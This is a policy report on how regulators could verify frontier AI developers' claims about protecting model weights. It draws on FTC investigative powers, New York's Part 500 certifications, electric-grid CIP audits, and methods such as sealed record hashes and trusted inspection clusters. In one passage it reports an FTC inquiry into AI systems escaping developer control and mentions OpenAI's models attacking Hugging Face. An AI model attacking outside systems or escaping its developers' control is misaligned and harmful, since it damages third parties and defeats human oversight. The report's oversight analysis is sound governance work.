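Business customers can count as consumers. The FTC has long treated small businesses that way, and both Zoom and GoDaddy sold to them. Very large customers are harder to treat as consumers because they have lawyers and can demand audit reports before signing a contract. More than 1,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $1 million each in the year before its stock market filing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. These customers probably care more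 about security than most individual subscribers do, but a court would expect them to protect themselves.

The FTC could avoid these problems by calling weak security an unfair practice. People harmed by a stolen model need not be the developer's customers, and they could not have protected themselves. But the FTC would have to show that substantial injury was likely, and nobody has good figures for how often thieves steal model weights or what they do with them. California's ban on false statements looks easier to use, because it covers claims about catastrophic risk regardless of their intended audience.

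### What the FTC can demand

The FTC can investigate without waiting for a breach. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony before any lawsuit. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In 2024 the FTC used this power to examine the large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it sent orders about chatbots and children to seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

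The FTC's October 2026 orders on personalised pricing show how much it can demand in a study. Companies had 45 days to reply, and the documents they had to provide included chat messages and material in AI tools such as Claude, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The FTC could use a similar order to ask every frontier developer for its register of weights and records of its latest simulated attack, then compare the answers, much as the EU's AI Office can. Neither tool lets FTC staff test the defences themselves.

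### The inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of leading AI developers. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it also covers METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. METR is a non-profit, and the FTC Act applies mainly to for-profit businesses, so the agency may be more interested in obtaining evidence from METR than in bringing a case against it.

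The FTC is investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for possible deception and unfairness, including harm to consumers from AI systems that escape their developers' control, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The investigation began before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but an official told Reuters that the attack had made the matter more urgent, as CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reports. The FTC asked OpenAI similar questions in 2023, in a 20-page letter that covered its security practices.

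On 14 October the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use these to build a deception case by comparing the companies' promises with their internal records, as the SEC did with SolarWinds. The published accounts don't mention model weights, but a request about safeguards could easily include them.

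On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to an FTC spokesperson, people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic filed its stock market documents the same day and warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also expected to keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, which weakens the claim that the scrutiny is disproportionate, though Anthropic is the only company the FTC has named as having to provide testimony.

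FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told AI companies to report incidents to the government immediately. Holding both positions may help him learn of incidents sooner, but it gives companies grounds to question whether the investigation is independent of the White House.

The FTC had announced no formal action or testimony date by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). If the inquiry ends in the usual settlement, how useful it is for checking claims about model weights will depend on whether the order covers the weights and what it requires the assessor to test.

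## Do signed compliance certifications make security claims more reliable?

The FTC usually requires a company's managers to certify its security only after it has brought a case against the company. New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to file signed statements on their compliance every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, under a 2017 cybersecurity regulation known as Part 500. The office that will run the RAISE Act is part of the same Department, so Part 500 is the obvious model if that office ever wants AI developers to sign similar statements.

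### The yearly filing

By 15 April each firm must file one of two documents about the previous calendar year, as the compliance vendor ComplianceForge explains. A certification of material compliance states that the firm materially complied with Part 500. An acknowledgement of noncompliance lists every section the firm did not materially comply with, describes how far it fell short, and gives a timetable for fixing the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign.

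A certification must be based on data and documents sufficient to "accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance. The firm keeps these records for five years but doesn't submit them with the certification.

This is stricter than the Department's original approach. Signers of the early form, which the law firm Shipman & Goodwin reproduced, confirmed that they had reviewed documents "as necessary" and certified compliance "to the best of" their knowledge, so an executive who had asked very few questions could sign it honestly.

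The Department added the acknowledgement in 2023. Under the old rule, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a firm that found any gap could not certify for that year, even if the gap was minor or quickly fixed. That put honest firms in an awkward position, since few large companies go a year without a lapse. Firms can now certify despite a trivial gap and admit a serious one. But Part 500 doesn't define "materially", and admitting a gap shows the regulator where to look, so some firms will be tempted to decide that an embarrassing gap is immaterial.

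The largest firms must also have their security audited. *Cybersecurity Program*, a section of the New York Department of Financial Services' Part 500, requires "class A" companies to "design and conduct independent audits". Broadly, these are firms with at least $20 million in annual revenue that, counting affiliates, have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue. The Department first proposed a yearly audit, but JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* notes that the final rule bases the frequency and scope of audits on the firm's risks. A firm may use its own internal auditors if they are free from management's influence. Class A companies must also monitor how people use powerful accounts, a control that would matter a great deal for protecting model weights.

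### How a false certification comes to light

The Department cannot check the facts behind every signature, so a false certification usually comes to light after a breach. Firms must report a cybersecurity incident to the Department within 72 hours. By December 2018 the Department had received about 1,000 of these notices, which its investigators and examiners reviewed together, according to *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation*, a memo by Vullo (2018), who was then head of the Department.

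*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.2* (2017) requires a firm to give the New York Department of Financial Services all documents relevant to its security programme on request. If the firm certified that it had a control and the records show that it didn't, the Department has a case without needing to prove what caused a breach.

In 2021, two related insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million. After phishing attacks on employees' email, the Department found that they had certified full compliance with Part 500 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* observes that many people at large organisations would think it reasonable to take some time over such a project and make a mistake in setting it up. In the law firm's reading, the Department would not tolerate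 the false certification. The companies could instead have documented the gap and a plan to close it.

The table gives five other cases.

| Company | Settlement | Penalty | What happened | Main failings alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services | March 2021 | $1.5 million | Intruder entered an employee's email account | Did not report the breach; no full risk assessment |
| Healthplex | August 2025 | $2 million | Phishing exposed an email account | No multi-factor authentication on email; no policy for deleting old data |
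| Eight car insurers | October 2025 | Over $19 million in total | Hackers took driver's licence numbers from online quoting systems | Poor protection of customer data |
| Delta Dental | April 2026 | $2.25 million | Thieves took about 60,000 files through a flaw in a file-transfer tool | Late report; kept files too long; poor response plan |
| Order Express | August 2026 | $250,000 | Ransomware encrypted just over half the servers | Weak risk assessment; update policy missed much of its software |

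In the Healthplex case, an employee typed a password into a fake page that promised an incoming fax. According to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*, the account held more than 100,000 emails. The New York Department of Financial Services made the company hire an independent auditor to examine its multi-factor authentication. *NYDFS Secures $2 Million Cybersecurity Settlement with Healthplex, Inc* (2025) notes that a state action in 2023 had already faulted Healthplex for the same missing control.

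Order Express reported its attack on time. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) says the Department began its investigation after receiving that notice. A firm that reports honestly therefore invites scrutiny, so the system works only if hiding a breach is riskier than reporting it. Delta Dental worked out in July 2023 that the thieves had consumer data but didn't tell the Department until December. Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS* lists the delay among the company's violations.

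Residential Mortgage Services is the most interesting case for AI regulators because the company had not reported its breach. The Department's examiners discovered it during an examination in 2020. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021) described the penalty as a possible sign of closer scrutiny. The case also showed that an authority with the power to examine firms can find what they leave out of their reports.

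Enforcement is slow. Almost four years passed between the attack on Order Express and the company's settlement. If a developer discovered a theft of model weights three years after it happened and the investigation took as long, a five-year retention rule might let the developer discard the most important records.

Signed certifications also seem to matter less in some recent cases. Hunton's list of Delta Dental's violations doesn't include a false certification, and neither does the list for Order Express in National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*. The Department could penalise both firms directly because Part 500 requires particular controls and policies. A certification matters most when a company's failing might otherwise look like an ordinary delay, as it might have at First Unum.

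### Do signatures change what companies do?

The cases above can't show whether signed certifications make security claims more reliable, because they include only firms that got caught. They would miss a company whose chief executive refused to sign until engineers fixed a problem. Better evidence would be how many firms switched from certifying to admitting gaps once the Department allowed it, and whether they then closed those gaps.

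There is more research on financial reporting. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company have had to certify its financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that, after the Act, companies became less likely to use accounting estimates to make their profits look better, but did more to raise profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to hit a target. The Act also changed audits and internal controls, among other things, so nobody can credit the improvement to signatures alone.

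Studies of how investors react to certifications have found mixed results. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the leaders of nearly 1,000 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that share prices hardly reacted, whether or not a company's leaders signed. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that shares in bank holding companies did rise when their chief executives certified. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from a signature. AI developers' defences are even harder to assess, but the theft of a model may never be discovered, whereas investors could expect false accounts to come out eventually.

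This research gives modest support for certification. Certification probably makes executives take more care over things that others can later check, but it may push bad behaviour towards things that others can't check. For example, a developer's leaders might ensure that every access review happened on time while paying less attention to whether a determined engineer could get round the whole system.

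The objection that certification mostly produces paperwork is fair for small firms. ArentFox Schiff's *New York Pushes For New Cybersecurity Requirements For Financial Services Companies* notes that New York requires a yearly filing from virtually every firm its financial regulator licenses, however small. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agents, explains that if the same person runs the agency and its cybersecurity, that person signs twice. In that case, the second signature adds no check. But the RAISE Act's main duties fall on a few very large companies, where the two signers would be different people and the cost would be trivial.

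Another objection is that personal responsibility will drive able people away from the top security job. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2023) argued that the Department's draft amendments stretched the security chief's role too far. Such worries became more concrete when the SEC sued Timothy Brown as well as SolarWinds. A security chief may know exactly what is wrong but lack the budget to fix it, so it would be unfair to make them sign alone.

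Part 500 reduces this problem by requiring the chief executive to sign too and allowing both signers to admit a gap. A security chief who says "I can't sign this until we fix the access system" has more influence than one who can only send a memo. The penalties in the cases above also fell on companies. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that threatened security chiefs with personal penalties for failing to stop a foreign intelligence service.

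The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that firms able to demonstrate compliance should be protected from liability. This would encourage firms to collect evidence, but it would be dangerous for model weights because a developer could meet every listed requirement, still lose its weights, and use the certificate to defend itself when the state investigated.

### Could New York add a certification to the RAISE Act?

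The RAISE Act doesn't require an executive to certify anything about security. It also doesn't expressly give the new office the power to examine developers, whereas New York's financial laws let the Department examine the firms it licenses.

The office could probably add a certification by rule, since it can make rules requiring additional reporting and a signed yearly statement is a kind of report. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Department's rulemaking authority under the Act as broad. The Part 500 certification is a precedent, since the Department created it by regulation, without a statute that specifically called for one.

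A developer could answer that the Department made that rule under much wider powers over firms it already licensed. The developer could add that legislators knew about Part 500, chose this Department, and still left certification out of a law they had just rewritten to match California's. The office would have a good chance of defending a rule that required companies to report facts with two signatures. Its case would be weaker if the rule made executives personally liable or gave officials access to any record they wanted.

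The office might also put the certification in the disclosure statement that developers must file every two years.

A certification wouldn't need a new penalty, because a false one would normally break the Act's existing ban on misleading statements. Requiring signers to keep the evidence they relied on would also make a good-faith defence much easier to test.

Copying Part 500 word for word would still be a mistake, partly because a bank certifies that it has followed the Department's rules, while a developer would be certifying that it had followed its own. An executive could safely sign for a promise as vague as "robust access controls". The rule should therefore specify questions that developers must answer, such as how many copies of the weights exist, who can approve access to them, and when someone last tried to steal them as a test.

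The second is how investigations begin. Part 500 relies on breach reports, but a developer apparently wouldn't have to report a theft of weights that injured nobody. Without such reports or examiners to prompt an investigation, a false certification could go undetected for years. The office could partly make up for this by requiring a dated index of the supporting records with each certification. An official could then ask about a missing test or an old access review, while the sensitive documents stayed with the developer. If the developer refused to produce a document, the office could still tell the Attorney General which one to request.

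### What could an executive sign about state attackers?

No executive could responsibly certify that a company's model weights are safe from a determined attack by a leading intelligence service. RAND's experts couldn't agree on what that would require, so "material compliance" would have no settled meaning. Honest executives would refuse to sign, leaving the office with certifications from overconfident ones.

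An executive can certify what the company has done. For example, the statement might say that the company designed its defences against a state group with 100 specialists and a year to work. It might also say that an outside team spent ten weeks in the spring trying to copy the weights, that the team succeeded once through an administrator's account, and that engineers closed that route by 30 June. An investigator could check each of these claims against records and show if one was false.

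The statement should also list what the testers didn't try, such as bribing staff or tampering with hardware before delivery. Otherwise a reader could easily mistake a narrow test for a general one.

For most developers, a document like the acknowledgement would be more truthful about the strongest attackers than a certification. The chief executive and security chief would sign a statement saying that they don't expect to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, explaining which defences are missing, and giving dates for the ones they can build. Developers could publish the admission that they don't expect to stop such an operation without helping an attacker much. The list of missing defences would have to stay confidential, and the Act's exemptions from New York's public-records law don't expressly cover such a document.

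## What have mandatory audits of electric utilities achieved?

New York's financial regulator usually checks a signed certification only after a breach. Auditors of American electric utilities, by contrast, examine security records and visit sites even when nothing has gone wrong. They check compliance with the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, mandatory rules dating from 2008.

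### Who writes the standards and what they cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, writes the standards with much help from the industry, whose members vote on drafts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, decides whether to approve them and can order changes. NERC delegates monitoring and enforcement to six regional bodies. According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), FERC can also enforce the standards itself and has run its own audits every financial year since 2016.

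The standards protect the computer systems that run power stations and high-voltage lines, but not local distribution. They cover devices whose failure or misuse could disrupt the grid within 15 minutes, and supporting systems such as firewalls and electronic door locks. They usually don't cover a utility's email and billing systems. Utilities rate the systems that are covered as low, medium or high impact. For example, they must rate a control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation as medium or high. Many of the detailed requirements apply only to systems with those two ratings.

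PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, puts the number of US organisations subject to the standards at 1,673.

### The 35-day patching rule

The requirement on software updates shows how specific the standards can be. Under NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a utility must list the sources it watches for security patches (updates that fix flaws). At least every 35 days, it must check what those sources have released and decide which patches apply to its equipment. It then has 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for dealing with the flaw another way.

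An auditor can check compliance with the patching standard from records alone. The standard lists examples of suitable evidence, such as a list of the sources a utility monitors for patches, dated evaluations of those patches, and a report from the update software showing when it installed each one. Two auditors with the same files should reach the same conclusion, which is rarely true of the promises in AI developers' frameworks.

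However, a utility can leave a serious flaw open for 70 days and still comply. It can take longer if it writes a plan, because the standard sets no maximum length for one and a designated manager can approve extensions. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management*, guidance from one of the regional bodies, still described the 35-day cycle in March 2026. A new version of the standard takes effect in 2028.

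### How an audit works

The regional body normally gives a utility about three months' notice of an audit. The utility fills in the body's worksheets, explaining how it complies with each requirement and which documents prove it. Auditors request complete lists, such as every device in scope, then choose a sample and ask for the detailed records behind it, so the utility can't show them only its best-kept equipment.

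FERC's auditors check whether a utility's documents are valid and sufficient. They also interview the people who do the work, watch them demonstrate their procedures and inspect equipment on site, so they can compare the written procedures with what engineers actually do.

Notice of an audit can by itself lead a utility to find and report problems. A penalty document from April (NERC 2019) describes a utility that discovered ten violations while preparing for an audit and reported most of them after the notification letter arrived. Advance warning also gives a careless company time to fix problems before the auditors arrive, but the company can't honestly produce a record of a check it skipped two years earlier.

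If auditors find a violation, the utility must fix it under a mitigation plan, and the regional body checks the repair. In one case listed in NERC (2019), an audit found that a utility had broken the rule on identifying and rating its systems. The violation lasted from July 2016 to July 2018, and the penalty was $0. The utility finished its mitigation work on 14 December 2018, and the regional body confirmed this four days later.

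More serious cases bring fines, often through a settlement. NERC files a notice of the penalty with FERC, which can review it. If FERC does not act by the deadline, which it can extend, the penalty stands (FERC, 2019).

### Leaving the evidence with the utility

Auditors need network diagrams, firewall settings and lists of equipment, all of which would help an attacker. In 2021, NERC introduced a "secure evidence locker" to limit the number of copies of these files. Utilities upload them to an isolated system, where auditors read them without taking them away, and NERC deletes them when they are no longer needed.

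A utility can also build its own locker to NERC's specifications and have the auditors read the evidence there. The sensitive files stay on the utility's systems, and the auditors leave with only their notes and conclusions. This protects the utility better, because a hacker who broke into NERC's systems wouldn't find every company's network diagrams there. But the auditors then depend on the company they are auditing to preserve the evidence, so they need a way to prove later that nobody has changed a file since they read it.

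An AI developer would probably welcome the same arrangement, though it has no clear right to one under the European Commission's procedural rules.

### The $10 million penalty

On 25 January 2019 NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a group of companies it didn't name. The previous record was $2.7 million. A week after the filing, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified the group as Duke Energy, citing industry sources. Duke's utilities served more than seven million electricity customers.

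The violations went back to 2015 and included poor patching and careless handling of laptops and other portable devices. The companies reported some of them, and routine audits found others. NERC said that none had caused a power cut, but that together they posed a serious risk to the grid.

In a 765-page file, NERC blamed the 127 violations on a "lack of management engagement, support, and accountability". Departments had worked in isolation and were confused about who was responsible for what, and compliance staff had become disconnected from security staff. These problems help explain why there were so many violations, because each missed deadline could look like a small local mistake. Earl Shockley, a consultant and former regulator, called it "a culture problem" in E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*.

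Duke's public statements gave no hint of this. Its spokesman told Utility Dive that the company made cybersecurity "a top priority" and was committed to "comprehensive, multi-layered" measures. If Duke was the company involved, the auditors' records showed how far its practice fell short of that description, which customers and investors could not have known. But the audits were slow to stop the violations, which accumulated over four years.

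The fine was tiny for a company with annual revenue of more than $20 billion. The companies also agreed to involve senior leaders in security, set up a central department to oversee the CIP standards and hold compliance drills every year, and these changes probably mattered more than the fine.

### Should the public know who broke the rules?

Regulators had kept the name secret because the company might find more gaps while overhauling its defences. Critics thought the secrecy protected the company's reputation as well as the grid. One of them, the campaigner Michael Mabee, had already used a freedom-of-information request to identify the company behind the previous record penalty. According to Mabee (2019), FERC refused at first but released the name, Pacific Gas & Electric, after he appealed. Pacific Gas & Electric had left sensitive information about the grid exposed on the internet until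 an outside security researcher warned it.

Mabee, the consumer group Public Citizen and others then tried to intervene in the 2019 case. FERC (2019) let the penalty stand and rejected their requests, because its policy allows outsiders to take part only if the penalised company asks for a review or FERC decides to hold one. A company that has agreed to a settlement has little reason to ask for a review. One commissioner, Richard Glick, agreed with the legal reasoning but argued that regulators should name companies responsible for numerous and significant violations, because managers would work harder to avoid the publicity.

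FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) proposed that these notices generally name the violator but leave out details that could help an attacker. The two staffs reversed their position in September 2020 after concluding from the comments they received that the security risks outweighed the benefits of transparency, according to S&P Global (2020). Since then, NERC has asked FERC to treat filings about CIP violations as confidential, and FERC has agreed to do so "in their entirety", according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations* (2020). That still appears to be the policy, so the public now learns less about a violation than it did in 2019.

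Secrecy is well justified while a company is still making repairs, but less so once the regional body has confirmed that they are finished. Regulators could then publish the company's name, the penalty and a general description of what went wrong. This would give the public most of the benefit Glick wanted without pointing attackers to an open weakness.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about the standards, has long argued that they can make utilities spend money in the wrong places. In *What should a NERC CIP vulnerability management requirement look like?*, he calls the patching rule "hugely expensive relative to the security benefit it provides". A utility has to track every security patch for each version of every product in the protected part of its network. The rule sets the same deadline for patching a trivial flaw as for patching one that attackers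 are already using, so staff may spend time on trivial flaws when they should be fixing more dangerous ones.

FERC's reports give this criticism some support. Each year from 2023 to 2025, its auditors found that most of the protections they examined met the mandatory requirements, but that some violations and security risks remained. They also recommended voluntary measures, which shows that they think a utility can comply with the standards and still have significant weaknesses.

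However, some failures in the 2025 findings also mattered for security. One utility had paid a contractor to make sure its firewall rules were necessary and up to date. The contractor didn't do the work and the utility didn't check, so unnecessary routes through the firewall stayed open. Other companies forgot to count small generators when they rated their control centres, and a control centre with too low a rating may lack protections it needs. Some of the companies FERC audited ran hundreds of small generators. In one example, more than 500 added up to over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to the megawatt.

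The findings on cloud computing fit the criticism better. The standards date from when utilities kept their equipment on their own premises, and they still don't mention cloud services. A utility that rents a system from a cloud company may be unable to prove that the provider's staff have passed background checks, or to record exactly how the provider has set up its machines. The utility could then fail an audit for lack of evidence even if the provider's security was better than its own.

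State intrusions show how much the audits can miss. In 2018 the US government reported that Russian state hackers had entered energy companies' networks and collected information about the systems that control industrial equipment. In 2024 it said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had entered the networks of energy companies and other infrastructure operators and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The security company Dragos later reported that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

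These intrusions show that a state's hackers can go unnoticed inside an energy company for a long time, and that auditors who check only the most important systems may miss them. They don't prove that the standards failed, because many of the affected systems were ordinary office networks, which the standards mostly don't cover, and the strictest requirements probably didn't apply to a small local utility like Littleton's.

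### What the standards have improved

The standards at least set a minimum level of security that utilities could no longer put off for lack of money. A security manager who wants to buy monitoring software can tell the finance department that the law requires it and auditors will ask to see it. The 2019 settlement had a similar effect on a larger scale, forcing senior managers to pay attention to work they had neglected. Nobody can say how many attacks the standards have prevented, because there is no similar group of large American utilities without them to compare against.

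Mandatory audits may also have helped to train people to secure a power grid. Regulators often depend on knowledge that only the industry has, which is why many scholars worry about "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to control. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's *Beyond regulatory capture* argues that thinking in terms of capture has limited our understanding of expertise and, as its subtitle suggests, looks at how regulation and expertise develop together. If they do develop together, a new AI regulator needn't wait until it has a full staff of experts, because writing the first rules and checking compliance would help to train them.

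The standards have also changed in response to criticism. In June 2025 FERC approved a requirement for utilities to monitor traffic inside their most important networks, to improve their chances of spotting intruders who have got past the outer defences. In March 2026 it approved stronger protections for low-impact systems, because attackers could do serious damage by hitting many of them at once. PolicyRisk estimates the cost at about $8.3 million a year across the industry, or roughly $5,000 per organisation.

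That month FERC also approved 11 updated standards that rely more on security objectives and less on particular types of equipment (FERC, *Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). This should make it easier for utilities to adopt new technology, but it led to a dispute over exceptions. Under the old rules, a utility whose equipment couldn't meet certain requirements had to apply for an exception and explain what it would do instead. NERC wanted to let utilities decide for themselves when an exception applied and defend the decision at their next audit. FERC objected that regulators wouldn't know how often this happened. It told NERC to set criteria and make utilities report each use of the exception, though they won't need approval in advance.

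### What an AI regulator could copy

The patching rule would be easy to adapt. A regulator could require developers to compare their register of model weights with their storage records every 35 days and, within a fixed time, delete or secure any copy missing from the register. An auditor could check the dates and choose a few servers to examine.

FERC's compromise on exceptions would also suit companies that build their systems in different ways. A developer could meet an objective using its own method, but would have to tell the regulator when it departed from the standard one. The EU Code already has a similar rule for replacement measures.

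The slow pace of the CIP process would be a much bigger problem in AI regulation. NERC submitted the updated standards in July 2024, FERC took until March 2026 to approve them, and they take effect in 2028. Utilities can tolerate this delay because much of their equipment stays in place for many years. AI developers change their systems from month to month, so a detailed rule could be out of date before the first audit. Rules for AI developers would work better if they contained lasting questions, such as who can copy the weights, and let the regulator quickly update what evidence it accepts.

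Auditors of utilities also see similar equipment at many companies, so they can learn what good practice looks like, and FERC can publish what it has learned without revealing which utility made which mistake. With only a few frontier developers, auditors would have fewer examples to compare, and it would be harder to keep each developer anonymous. But a small team could visit every developer each year.

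Those visits would have to include developers' computing suppliers. FERC holds utilities responsible for their contractors' work, and an AI regulator should likewise hold developers responsible when they keep weights on rented servers. The developer's contract would need to give auditors access to the supplier's records and buildings, or the auditors could run into the same gaps in the evidence that FERC found.

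Even a very good audit of this kind would not settle a developer's claim that it can keep out state attackers. An auditor could confirm that the developer had installed every available patch on time, but patches don't protect against flaws that states know about and keep secret.

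## Can a claim be verified without revealing the defences?

Evidence strong enough to prove that a defence works often includes what an attacker would need to get round it. An auditor who confirms that a company patches its machines on time also learns which machines it runs and which flaws are still open. A report on how far hired attackers got is some of the best evidence a regulator can have, but a thief could use it to follow the same steps.

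Anyone who holds evidence about a developer's defences becomes another target. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a paper on supervising banks' AI models, points out that each outside examiner who reviews a model's weights adds another place they could leak from. Descriptions of defences can leak in the same way. A spy who can't infiltrate a developer might still be able to bribe an assessor's junior employee or break into a regulator's file server.

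The risk of revealing defences is a reason to design checks carefully, but it does not justify refusing them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation by outsiders.

### Which details help an attacker?

A network map, a list of unpatched flaws and the names of staff who can open the weights would all save an attacker work. RAND grades attackers in its security levels partly by how long they can keep trying, so a document that saves them a month of scouting matters. Some of these details, such as the list of flaws, lose most of their usefulness to an attacker once engineers make repairs.

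A developer should be able to publish which attacker its defences are meant to stop, what kinds of controls it uses, and the date and scope of its last review. A foreign intelligence service gains little from learning that a developer encrypts its weights, because it would have assumed so.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a developer's protection is poor if it would fail once people knew how it worked. Officials should therefore be suspicious of a company that won't even name the type of control it uses.

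The argument is weaker for a whole company than for a cipher. A developer can replace a leaked key in minutes, but it can't quickly replace its buildings, network or staff. Any large network also contains flaws that nobody has found, and a map of the network shows attackers where to look for them. Some defences, such as the fake weights that Anthropic planned to use as bait, depend on surprise. A developer can say that it uses bait without much risk, as long as it doesn't reveal which copy is fake.

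### A trusted assessor

A developer can show an outside expert everything relevant and let the expert give the regulator only the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information can't replace this, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

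How much a regulator can rely on an assessor's conclusions depends on what the assessor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2 relies less on the company's own statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A regulator that relies on an assessor today therefore has to accept that a determined developer might fool the assessor.

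Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. The same paper proposes that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stops being true. A finding about who can copy a model's weights might lapse, for instance, when the developer moves the weights to a different cloud provider.

Developers see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments complement a company's internal processes but cannot replace them. Its report leaves out assessments of regulatory compliance, so an official can't assume that an assessment done for a developer answers a regulator's questions. Outside assessment also fails if the assessor lacks the skill or the independence to contradict the client.

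### Inspection on the developer's premises

Officials can read the evidence at the developer's offices and leave with only their notes, much as grid auditors do when a utility keeps its own evidence locker. They learn more than they would from an assessor's summary, without storing a copy of the files on a government server.

Arms control inspectors have made such visits for decades. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that representatives of the inspected country accompany nuclear inspectors continuously. This RAND working paper covers treaties on AI development, not companies' general cybersecurity, but some of its methods would transfer.

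One proposal is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers for running checks on secret data. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, so the developer can't tamper with the test. The developer controls the room, so it can block radio signals, supervise the operators and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Only an agreed result leaves the room, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". A regulator could use the cluster to compare a developer's access logs with its list of authorised staff without taking either away.

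Even one-word answers can reveal a secret if inspectors are allowed to ask enough questions. The developer will therefore want to see the tests in advance, but Baker and colleagues warn that seeing them makes it easier for the developer to cheat.

Inspectors also see only what is in the rooms they enter on the day. Even a surprise visit to one data centre won't reveal an extra copy of the weights in another.

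### Sealed records

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer could calculate the hash of its full security records every quarter, publish it and lock the records away. After a theft, the regulator would demand the records and recalculate the hash. If it matched the published hash, the regulator would know that the company had not changed the records since publishing it.

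Until the records are opened, the regulator learns only that the developer had a particular file on a particular date. But the developer is committed to that file, so it can't improve its access policy after a breach and backdate it, or quietly remove an engineer's warning.

California and New York could easily add hashes to their rule that developers keep unredacted frameworks for five years. The state could then check whether it had received the original. Auditors who leave evidence with the company they are auditing could also use hashes to prove later whether anyone had altered it.

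A regulator can also use sealed records without waiting for an incident. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could give a verifier hashes of its data on how people use a model. The verifier would pick some hashes at random, without seeing the data, and the developer would store the matching data for later analysis. An official could similarly collect a hash of each day's access log, then ask to read the logs from ten randomly chosen days. The developer couldn't rewrite those logs after learning which days the official had picked.

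A hash can prove that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate, so a developer could hash a false log. It could also hash several contradictory versions and later reveal the most flattering one, unless the rules allowed only one per period. It might claim to have lost the file, so the law would have to penalise that too. And if a record is short and predictable, an attacker can guess its contents, hash each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

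### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a regulator check a machine from a distance by comparing the hardware's signed report with the measurements of approved software. For example, the regulator could learn, without seeing the weights or the network, that a server decrypts the weights only inside software with no export function. How much this proves depends on the hardware, on whether the list of approved software is up to date, and on trust in the chip maker's systems, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.

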